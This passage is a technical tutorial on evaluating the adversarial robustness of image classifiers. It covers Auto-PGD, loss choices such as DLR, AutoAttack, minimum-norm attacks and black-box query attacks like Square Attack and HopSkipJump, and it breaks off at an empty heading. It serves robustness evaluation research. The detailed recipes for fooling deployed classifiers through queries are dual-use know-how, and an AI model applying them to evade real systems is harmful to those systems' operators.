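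Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, returned to the fixed budget and addressed PGD's step size. A bad step size can make PGD fail however long it runs. In the one-dimensional example with a step of 0.8, the attack moves from δ = 0 to δ = 0.8, where the margin is 0.04 and now slopes upwards, so the next step goes back to 0. The attack then alternates between these two points forever.

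Their attack, *Auto-PGD*, starts with large steps to explore the permitted set and shortens them when progress slows. It also uses *momentum*, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. With gₖ as the direction of an ordinary PGD step, the update is

z = P(xₖ + η gₖ),

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The step size η starts at 2ε, which under ℓ∞ is the full width of the permitted range. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these holds:

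- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. In the one-dimensional example, only half the steps lower the margin, so the attack cuts the step size from 0.8 to 0.4 and returns to δ = 0.8, the better of the two points it was looping between. Ignoring momentum, the next step lands on δ = 0.4, where the margin is −0.04 and the model makes an error.

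Auto-PGD requires the evaluator to choose only the number of steps. With cross-entropy as the loss, it beat the best of six versions with fixed step sizes on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, where a very large fixed step size did better.

### What the attack should maximise

An attacker wants the model to make an error, but an error is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so the attack has to maximise something else. The simplest choice is *cross-entropy*, the usual training loss.

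Raising the cross-entropy loss does not always bring a model closer to an error. Suppose the model assigns one altered image's true label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, and the model is right. For another altered image, it assigns the true label 0.45 and a single other label 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the model is wrong. An attack that chose the image with the higher loss would choose the first and miss the error.

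Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change any prediction, but when the model is right, it pushes the true label's probability much closer to 1. The gradient then becomes so small that the computer may round it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

The *margin loss* is the correctness margin with its sign reversed:

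margin loss = highest other logit − true label's logit.

This difference is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so raising it always moves the model closer to an error. Carlini and Wagner compared taking the difference between logits with taking it between probabilities. With random target labels on MNIST and pixels written in terms of w, the attack succeeded every time using logits but only 44% of the time using probabilities.

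Their explanation is that a probability barely changes near the original image but changes very quickly near an adversarial example. In one of their measurements, the average gradient of a loss based on probabilities was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the attack moving is therefore far too large once the attack gets close to an adversarial example.

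The margin loss still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the *difference-of-logits ratio* (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the true label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither difference.

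The next table shows the three losses for a model with three labels. The true label's logit comes first, and the model is right in every row.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

While the model classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0. The attack can raise it by bringing the second-highest logit up to the true label's while the third stays lower, which moves the model directly toward an error. The formula needs at least three labels, so it can't be used on a spam filter that has only two.

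Across the same 43 models, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. DLR was also more reliable than the margin loss. On individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### Aiming at a particular label

An attacker can make FGSM targeted by using the loss for the target label and subtracting the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more likely.

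Targeting is useful even when any error would do. Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the true label leads label A by 1 + 0.8δ and label B by 1.5 − 2δ. At δ = 0, A is the closer rival, so an untargeted attack on the margin moves δ down to −1, where the true label still leads A by 0.2 and the attack fails. An attack aimed at B moves δ up and causes an error once δ passes 0.75.

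An evaluator can run one targeted attack for each of several wrong labels and count the input as broken if any run makes the model misclassify it. Scionis and colleagues write that the target only guides the search, so a run that ends on some other wrong label still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest result.

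When the attacker needs the model to output a particular label, the choice of label affects the reported result. Carlini and Wagner gave results for a random wrong label, the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. An evaluator who reports only one of these should say which.

For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein used a variant of DLR:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

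The denominator had to change because the original can cancel the numerator. If the true label ranks first and the target third, the original denominator equals z_y − z_t, so the loss stays at −1 however close the two logits get.

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared an untargeted Auto-PGD attack, repeated from five random starts, with targeted runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong labels. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest drop was from 48.4% to 35.9%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

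More recent work has closed much of this gap. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) starts Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which gives a strong first direction, and then switches to DLR. The best version also begins the DLR phase with a few steps that move away from an unlikely label, which the model ranks tenth. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 model.

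| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Untargeted, DLR only | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Untargeted, DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 seconds |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 seconds |
| The same, with the extra steps | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

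Reversing the order of the losses makes the attack worse than using DLR alone. The improved untargeted attack was slightly weaker than the targeted one on all 12 models, by at most 0.7 percentage points. It is also seven times faster, so it is a good choice for repeated testing during development, when speed matters more than a difference this small.

### Letting the budget move

Auto-PGD still needs a budget set in advance. The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't, but its search over c takes extra computation. Other researchers looked for ways to find the smallest change with less computation. *DeepFool* treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest error this approximation predicts, and repeats until it finds a real one. It is fast but usually stops at a larger change than necessary. Some later attacks follow the *decision boundary*, the border between inputs that the model gets right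 and wrong, but each step requires a fairly large computation.

The *Fast Minimum-Norm* (FMN) attack, introduced by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoids both the trade-off constant and the computationally intensive steps. It is essentially PGD with a budget ε that changes as the attack runs. Each round adjusts ε and then the perturbation δ.

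Until the attack has found its first error, it estimates how far away one is:

ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖.

The ℓ∞ version of the attack uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the ℓ2 version uses the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ1 version uses the ℓ∞ norm. For the three-entry linear classifier, these give the exact distances, which are 0.6/4 = 0.15, 0.6/√6 ≈ 0.245 and 0.6/2 = 0.3, respectively. For a neural network, the result is only an estimate, and the attack repeats the calculation from each new point.

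Once the attack has found an error, it changes the budget by a proportion γ:

- If the current input causes an error, ε becomes ε(1 − γ), or the size of the smallest successful change so far if that is lower.
- If the model is right again, ε becomes ε(1 + γ).

The attack then moves δ a short step in the direction that lowers the margin, projects it onto the new budget and clips the pixels to valid values. Both γ and the step size shrink during the run, so the budget oscillates around the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts.

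To see the effect in the one-dimensional example, suppose the attack starts from the error at δ = 0.5 and takes steps large enough to keep δ at the edge of the budget. The rates below are illustrative.

| Budget ε | Margin at δ = ε | Prediction | Next change to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | −0.050 | Wrong | Shrink by 30% |
| 0.350 | −0.028 | Wrong | Shrink by 30% |
| 0.245 | 0.015 | Right | Grow by 20% |
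| 0.294 | −0.008 | Wrong | Shrink by 10% |
| 0.265 | 0.005 | Right | Grow by 5% |
| 0.278 | −0.001 | Wrong | |

After five changes, the smallest error is at 0.278, and the true minimum is about 0.276. The attack returns the smallest successful change it has found, even if the last round fails.

In tests by Pintor and colleagues, FMN often came within 10% of its final distance in fewer than 50 steps. It was slower on some robust models, and it took 631 steps on one MNIST model under ℓ1. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images can slow the first steps. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up paper, describes a version that starts with an unlimited budget, so that the attack can explore freely before the constraint tightens.

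Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to Auto-PGD in 2026. They rated Auto-PGD among the best attacks for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but an evaluator had to run it repeatedly at different budgets to get a distance. Their minimum-norm version finds one in a single run. It makes the same kind of first estimate as FMN, then shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful change after a success and expands it after a failure.

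The step size changes in proportion to the radius. The attack keeps the checkpoints, but after halving the step size it returns to its best adversarial example rather than to the point with the highest loss, which may be much further from the original input than necessary. The ℓ1 version drops momentum, updates only some of the entries at each step, and projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the budget and the pixel limits.

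### A whole robustness curve from one run

The distances from a minimum-norm attack give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget ε, and plotting these estimates against ε gives the *robustness curve*. Pintor and colleagues set the distance to zero for an input the model already gets wrong, and to infinity for one on which the attack finds no error.

Suppose an ℓ∞ attack on ten images returns the distances 0, 0.004, 0.011, 0.013, 0.019, 0.024, 0.028, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.060. Counting the distances above each budget gives these points on the curve:

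| Budget ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

If a second attack finds an error at 0.030 for the image whose distance was 0.035, the evaluator keeps the smaller value. The estimate at 8/255 falls to 20%, and the other four figures stay the same.

A fixed-budget attack requires a separate run for each point on a curve. To get a curve from AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results. A fixed-budget attack still makes sense when only one ε matters, because it uses no steps to make a successful change smaller.

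### Changing only a few pixels

The ℓ0 norm is hard to use with all these methods because it counts changed entries. Changing a pixel by 0.001 raises the count by one, and changing it further adds nothing. The count therefore has no useful gradient for finding which pixels an attack could easily leave unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they restored the pixels that had contributed least and prevented the attack from changing them again, stopping when the attack could no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. FMN keeps the largest entries of δ at each step.

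Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. One simple choice is δ²/(δ² + σ) for each entry, with a small positive σ. If σ = 0.001, a change of 0.001 counts as about 0.001 and a change of 0.5 as about 0.996, so the total is close to the number of entries that changed substantially. σ-zero also sets very small changes to zero, and adjusts the cutoff as it runs to balance causing an error against changing few entries.

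Evaluators should check whether an ℓ0 figure for colour images is a count of pixels or of individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change instead of three.

### The attacks side by side

The totals below count each forward pass and each backward pass as one, and they use settings from published experiments. Some papers count only forward passes, which halves the total. For the last three attacks, the totals are the limits that Scionis and colleagues set for one run, and an evaluator can stop earlier.

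| Attack | Formulation | Norms | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget, one step | ℓ∞ | 2 passes |
| PGD | Fixed budget, fixed step size | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 2 passes per step |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimum norm, with a search over c | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞, in separate versions | About 400,000 passes per target for ℓ2, at 20 rounds of 10,000 steps |
| Auto-PGD | Fixed budget, automatic step size | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | About 200 passes for 100 steps, or 1,800 with nine targets |
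| FMN | Minimum norm, with a moving budget | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1,000 passes for 500 steps |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD | Minimum norm, with a moving budget | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 1,000 passes for 500 steps |
| σ-zero | Minimum norm, with a smooth count of changes | ℓ0 | 1,000 passes for 500 steps |

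## Setting the strength of the attack

An attack's *strength* is how hard it searches for inputs that fool the model within a fixed perturbation budget ε. It depends on the number of steps, the number of restarts, the loss and the target labels. A stronger attack can lower the measured robust accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value for that budget. Raising ε can also lower the measured accuracy, but the result then describes robustness to larger perturbations.

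Suppose an attack fails on 80% of inputs at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the evaluator suspects that this figure overstates the model's robustness. Raising the limit to 16/255 may make the attack succeed on nearly every input, but it won't show whether the 80% was accurate. To test that, the evaluator needs a stronger attack at 8/255.

If the threat model limits the attacker's computation, the evaluator should stay within that limit. Otherwise the attack has no natural maximum strength, and the evaluator stops when further searching finds almost no new errors.

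### Steps

With more steps, an attack can follow the loss further and correct its direction more often. It needs at least enough steps to cross the permitted set. Under ℓ∞, n steps of size η can move a pixel by at most nη. If ε is 8/255 and η is 1/255, an attack that starts at the original image needs eight steps to move a pixel to the edge of the set. If it moved the pixel the wrong way, it needs another 16 to reach the opposite edge.

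Beyond that minimum, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50. A flat loss curve shows only that this search has stopped making progress, and a different search might still find a higher loss.

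Auto-PGD makes better use of extra steps because its step-size schedule depends on the total number of steps. Croce and Hein ran it with limits between 25 and 1,000 steps. With a higher limit, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the attack spent longer exploring with large steps. An evaluator therefore needs a separate run for each limit, since step 100 of a 1,000-step run doesn't show what a 100-step run would have found.

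To test for convergence, the evaluator can run the attack on a few hundred images and keep doubling the number of steps. Suppose robust accuracy on 500 images is 57.2% with 50 steps, 55.4% with 100, 55.0% with 200 and 55.0% with 400. Going from 100 to 200 steps breaks two more images, and going from 200 to 400 breaks no more. The evaluator might use 100 steps during development and 200 for the final figure. In every run, an image should count as broken if the model misclassified it at any step, even if the model classified it correctly at a later step.

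### Restarts

A *restart* repeats the attack from a new random point within the budget. This helps when the loss has several peaks and an earlier run reached only a low one. If each run has an independent 50% chance of breaking an input, at least one of five runs succeeds 97% of the time. If the chance is 1%, five runs succeed only 5% of the time, and 180 runs succeed 84% of the time. The first few restarts break the easy inputs, and the results can then seem to settle while many harder inputs remain unbroken.

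A more informative test is to count the inputs that exactly one run broke. The evaluator runs every restart on the same sample, including inputs that earlier runs broke. The count divided by the number of runs estimates how many new inputs the next run will break. If ten runs on 500 images leave 20 that only one run broke, an eleventh run should break about two more. When this estimate is close to zero, more restarts of the same attack are probably not worth the computation, although a different attack might still find errors.

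### Losses and targets

More steps and restarts won't help if the loss has no useful gradient. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while targeted runs with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

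An evaluator should try a second loss before adding more steps. If attacks using the two losses produce very different error rates at the same number of steps, the weaker attack is failing. Similar error rates are less conclusive, because both attacks rely on gradients from the same model and may fail for the same reason.

The number of target labels also affects the attack's strength. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so nine targeted runs cover every wrong label. ImageNet has 1,000, so nine runs usually cover only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. The evaluator can try the next nine labels on a sample of images the model still classifies correctly, and stop adding labels when a new batch causes no new errors.

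Trying different targets is often a better use of computation than repeating one untargeted attack. However, the targeted attack in Croce and Hein's comparison used nearly twice as many steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Combining attacks input by input

Two attacks with similar success rates may break different inputs. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images. Attack A breaks 350 of those 900 and attack B breaks 340, with 300 images in common.

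| Attacks used | Images broken | Images still correct | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 350 | 550 | 55% |
| B alone | 340 | 560 | 56% |
| A and B | 350 + 340 − 300 = 390 | 510 | 51% |

The correct figure is 51%. Reporting the lower of the two separate figures, 55%, ignores 40 errors already found with B. The evaluator therefore has to record which images each attack succeeded on, because the two totals don't show the overlap.

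Once A has broken an image, there is no need to run B on it. The order of the attacks therefore affects the amount of computation, but not the final 51%. Suppose A takes 200 forward and backward passes per image and B takes 1,800. Running A first takes 900 × 200 + 550 × 1,800 = 1,170,000 passes. Running B first takes 900 × 1,800 + 560 × 200 = 1,732,000, about 48% more.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks built on this principle. It runs them in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed to break.

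| Order | Attack | Setting per input | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | Breaks the easy inputs cheaply |
| 2 | Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | Nine labels, 100 steps each | Finds errors that the untargeted search misses |
| 3 | Targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Nine labels, 100 steps each | Searches for the smallest change instead of the highest loss |
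| 4 | Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | Searches without gradients |

FAB is a minimum-norm attack. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true label and the target label as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it, while staying close to the original image. Its result counts as a success if the change is within ε. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version because the untargeted one needs a gradient for every label at every step, which takes too much computation with hundreds of labels. Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the model's scores to decide which changes to keep.

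AutoAttack needs no tuning because Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, using the same ones for every data set and norm, and Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. Fixed settings make results from different laboratories easier to compare and prevent a developer from accidentally choosing settings that make a defence look good. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A fixed ensemble can still miss errors that an adaptive attack would find.

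In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 models without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The largest was on an MNIST model, from 64.25% to zero. In nine tests on models with random components, a modified version of AutoAttack also gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure every time.

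The exception among the 49 models had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The published figure came from a version of PGD that ran 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack used at most 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, so running several different attacks can replace many restarts of a single attack.

The table shows the measured robust accuracy of five models under each attack, under all four combined and in the original papers.

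| Model | Clean | Untargeted Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
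| Alternative to cross-entropy training, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the combination lowers accuracy only 0.3 points further than the best single attack. Against the model from bilateral adversarial training, it lowers accuracy 2.2 points further. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump abruptly. FAB failed completely against this defence, but it was vulnerable to Square Attack.

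Across the 49 models, targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable component. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the other three was at least 58 points behind on some model. Square Attack was usually weak on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest on almost every MNIST model.

The default settings don't guarantee convergence. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all model, accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0%, although they measured the 8.0% on only 500 images. If the last attack in the sequence is still breaking many inputs, the evaluator should keep attacking.

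### How researchers use it in 2026

AutoAttack is still a standard test, including in research that isn't mainly about robustness. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training photos. They ran all four of AutoAttack's attacks and counted an input as correct only if the model still classified it correctly under every one.

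At an ε of 0.031, about 8/255, every defence had a robust accuracy at or near zero, so Torp and colleagues added smaller budgets. At 0.0005, an undefended face-recognition network kept 89.9% accuracy, while the same type of network with one of the defences had 0%. Reducing ε was right, because a stronger attack can't lower a figure that is already zero. The smaller budget is useful for comparing the models but doesn't represent a practical attack, because a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one colour step, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

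### What an evaluator can cut

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They tested three conventional robust models and one that used k-winners-take-all on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the results for one conventional model and the k-winners-take-all model, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and without random starts. The pass counts are averages per image and include all attacks up to that point.

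| Attacks run so far | Conventional model: images broken | Passes | k-winners-take-all: images broken | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted Auto-PGD | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| Adding targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| Adding FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Adding Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On each of the three conventional models, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most two images out of 1,000 that the first two attacks had missed. The first two attacks took about a quarter of the running time. Starting from a random point instead of the original image changed the full ensemble's success rate by at most half a percentage point on any model.

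Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and saving the full ensemble for models suspected of having misleading gradients. But it is hard to know which models to suspect. On the k-winners-take-all model, the two Auto-PGD attacks left 24.4% of the images unbroken, which does not look obviously wrong, but Square Attack then reduced this to 13.5%. It is safer to run Square Attack on a sample of the unbroken images every time. The evidence for dropping FAB is stronger because it broke almost no additional images on any of the four models, though these tests covered only CIFAR-10.

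An evaluator can also replace the nine targeted runs with the improved untargeted attack from Al-Najjar and Jelasity. It was seven times as fast in a test with one run per image, but the saving shrinks with more restarts. On the four models where they used five restarts, it saved only 41% to 47% of the time.

There is less reason to run both targeted and untargeted attacks, because adding any of the untargeted attacks to the targeted one lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points across the 12 models.

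The effect of using fewer steps is harder to assess. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, dropped FAB, used 40 steps instead of 100 and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images. The accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than on RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack. Wang attributes the difference to borderline inputs that the model would have misclassified under a longer attack.

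The smaller sample could also explain it. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set is 2,500 images, and at an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,500) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

A difference of 0.5 points is well within that range, so it doesn't show how much the shorter attack changes the measured accuracy. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both versions on the same images.

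Wang argues that comparisons between models remain fair because every model faced the same settings. They are fair only if the shorter attack misses a similar share of errors on each model. The paper's defence makes gradients less reliable, so a shorter attack may miss more errors on the defended models than on the originals. Wang added attacks designed for this problem, which helps, but the smallest improvement the paper reports is 0.4 points, which is too small to establish without the full attack.

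### A procedure for a small compute budget

An evaluator with one graphics processor and a few hours might do the following for a classifier with ten labels. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Choose 1,000 test images at random before running any attack. Count those the model already gets wrong as broken.
2. Run untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 100 steps on the rest.
3. Run targeted Auto-PGD with DLR on the unbroken images, using nine labels and 100 steps each.
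4. Choose 100 of the images that are still unbroken and run Square Attack on them with 5,000 queries. If it breaks any, run it on all the unbroken images.
5. Run the targeted attack again on the same 100 images with 400 steps. If it breaks more than one, repeat step 3 with 400 steps on every unbroken image.

Suppose the model classifies 900 images correctly, and still gets 600 right after the untargeted attack and 550 after the targeted attack. The procedure takes about 2.5 million passes if neither check makes the model misclassify an image. At the rates Melis and colleagues measured, the full AutoAttack would take about 55 million passes on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

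Even if the checks on 100 images find no errors, a small problem may remain. An attack that could break 3% of the unbroken images would have about a 5% chance of breaking none of the 100. Testing only 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 1.6 points at an accuracy of 55%, which is too large to tell apart two models whose accuracies differ by one point.

### A procedure for a large compute budget

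With more computation available, the evaluator can start with the standard test and then concentrate on the inputs that survive it.

1. Run AutoAttack with its default settings on the whole test set, and record the result separately so that others can compare it with published figures.
2. On a sample of the unbroken inputs, increase one setting at a time. Try 200 and then 400 steps, ten restarts, more target labels if there are more than ten in total, and more queries for Square Attack.
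3. Record how many new inputs each change breaks and how many passes it takes. Apply the most productive changes to all the unbroken inputs.
4. Repeat until doubling the total computation breaks fewer than 0.1% of the test inputs, which is ten out of 10,000. Choose this threshold before seeing the results.
5. Use the remaining computation for attacks designed around the particular defence, and add every input they break to the combined total.

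## Attacking without access to the model's internals

The strongest attacks so far need the model's gradient, which an ordinary user of a deployed system usually can't calculate. A black-box attacker has to find a useful direction in which to perturb the input from the system's scores, its labels, or the gradient of a different model.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A *score-based attack* uses the probabilities that a system returns with its answers. If the system returns a probability for every label, the attacker can compute the correctness margin m exactly, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

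The attacker can then measure the margin's slope with *finite differences*. For each entry of the input, they query the system once with that entry slightly higher and once with it slightly lower:

slope for entry i ≈ [m(x + h eᵢ) − m(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ is 1 in entry i and 0 elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, m(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ². With h = 0.01, the two answers around δ = 0 are 0.1901 and 0.2101, which give the correct slope of −1. ZOO, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists among the best-known query attacks, estimates gradients with finite differences.

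A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 entries, so estimating one full gradient by raising and lowering each entry in turn takes 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, that is more than eight hours, and an attack with 100 steps would take about 35 days. Only raising each entry, and comparing the model's output with its output for the unaltered picture, would still take about half as many queries.

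Practical attacks therefore often change all the entries at once. The attacker picks a random direction r, measures the slope along it with two queries, multiplies r by that slope, and averages the results over several directions. For the linear classifier with weights (1, −2, 1), the direction (1, −1, 1) has a slope of 4 and contributes (4, −4, 4), while (1, 1, 1) has a slope of 0 and contributes nothing. The average, (2, −2, 2), differs from the true gradient but has the same signs, so an ℓ∞ attack would take the same step.

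The estimate is much rougher for a real picture. With n random directions and d entries, a short step along the estimate lowers the margin roughly √(n/d) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. For 100 directions and 150,528 entries, that is about 2.6%. But the estimate takes 200 queries instead of 301,056, so the attacker still makes about 39 times as much progress per query.

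### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced gradient estimation with *random search*. The ℓ∞ version of their attack, the last of AutoAttack's four components, works as follows:

1. Change every colour value by +ε or −ε, clip the picture to valid values and query the system.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε at random for each colour.
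3. Query the system again. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the old values.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the system makes an error or the queries run out.

On the three-entry classifier, with a budget of 0.2, the search changes single entries instead of squares. If the attack starts by raising every entry, the score is left at 0.6. Lowering the first entry instead brings the score to 0.2, so the attack keeps that change. Lowering the second raises the score to 0.8, so the attack undoes it. Lowering the third brings the score to −0.2, which is an error. With four queries, the attack has found the worst change the budget allows.

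On a real picture, one query can test a change to a 50 × 50 square, which covers 7,500 colour values. Measuring their slopes separately would take 15,000 queries. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that squares also suit networks with convolutional filters, because these filters respond to groups of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues' untargeted attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack they compared it with.

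### Attacks that see only the label

A *decision-based attack* uses only the model's predicted labels. Almost every small change to the original image leaves the correct label unchanged, so the labels don't show the attacker which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. The attacker therefore starts from an image that already gets a different label, such as a photo of another object, and moves it towards the original while keeping its label different from the original's.

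*Boundary Attack*, the earliest of these methods, starts from an image the model mislabels and changes it in small random steps. It keeps a step if the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original. Each query reveals only whether the label is wrong, so progress is slow. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first version needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

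*HopSkipJump*, which *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced, uses the labels to estimate a direction. Each round has three steps:

1. Search between the original and the current wrong image for the decision boundary, halving the interval with each query.
2. Try many small random changes around the boundary point. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong and as negative if it is right. The average points towards the region of errors.
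3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, then start the next round.

*PopSkipJump* (2021) explains that each round's starting step size is the distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number, and that the number of random changes grows with that same square root. Later rounds therefore take shorter steps and use more random changes to estimate the direction.

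The table shows one round on the three-entry classifier, with an illustrative step size. The attacker sees only whether each label is right, but the table includes the scores to show why the method works.

| Stage | Input | Score | ℓ2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Starting error | (0.6, 0.9, 1.0) | −0.2 | 1.13 |
| After the boundary search | (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) | 0 | 0.85 |
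| After a step along (−1, 1, −1) | (0.3, 1.0, 0.5) | −1.2 | 0.99 |
| After the next boundary search | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0.33 |

For simplicity, the attacker tests the boundary point by raising one entry at a time. Raising the first or third entry restores the correct label, but raising the second doesn't, which gives the direction (−1, 1, −1). Another round with a step of 0.2 reduces the distance to 0.254, close to the true minimum of 0.245. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump also outperformed Boundary Attack against several MNIST defences with the same number of queries.

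### Queries that raise an alarm

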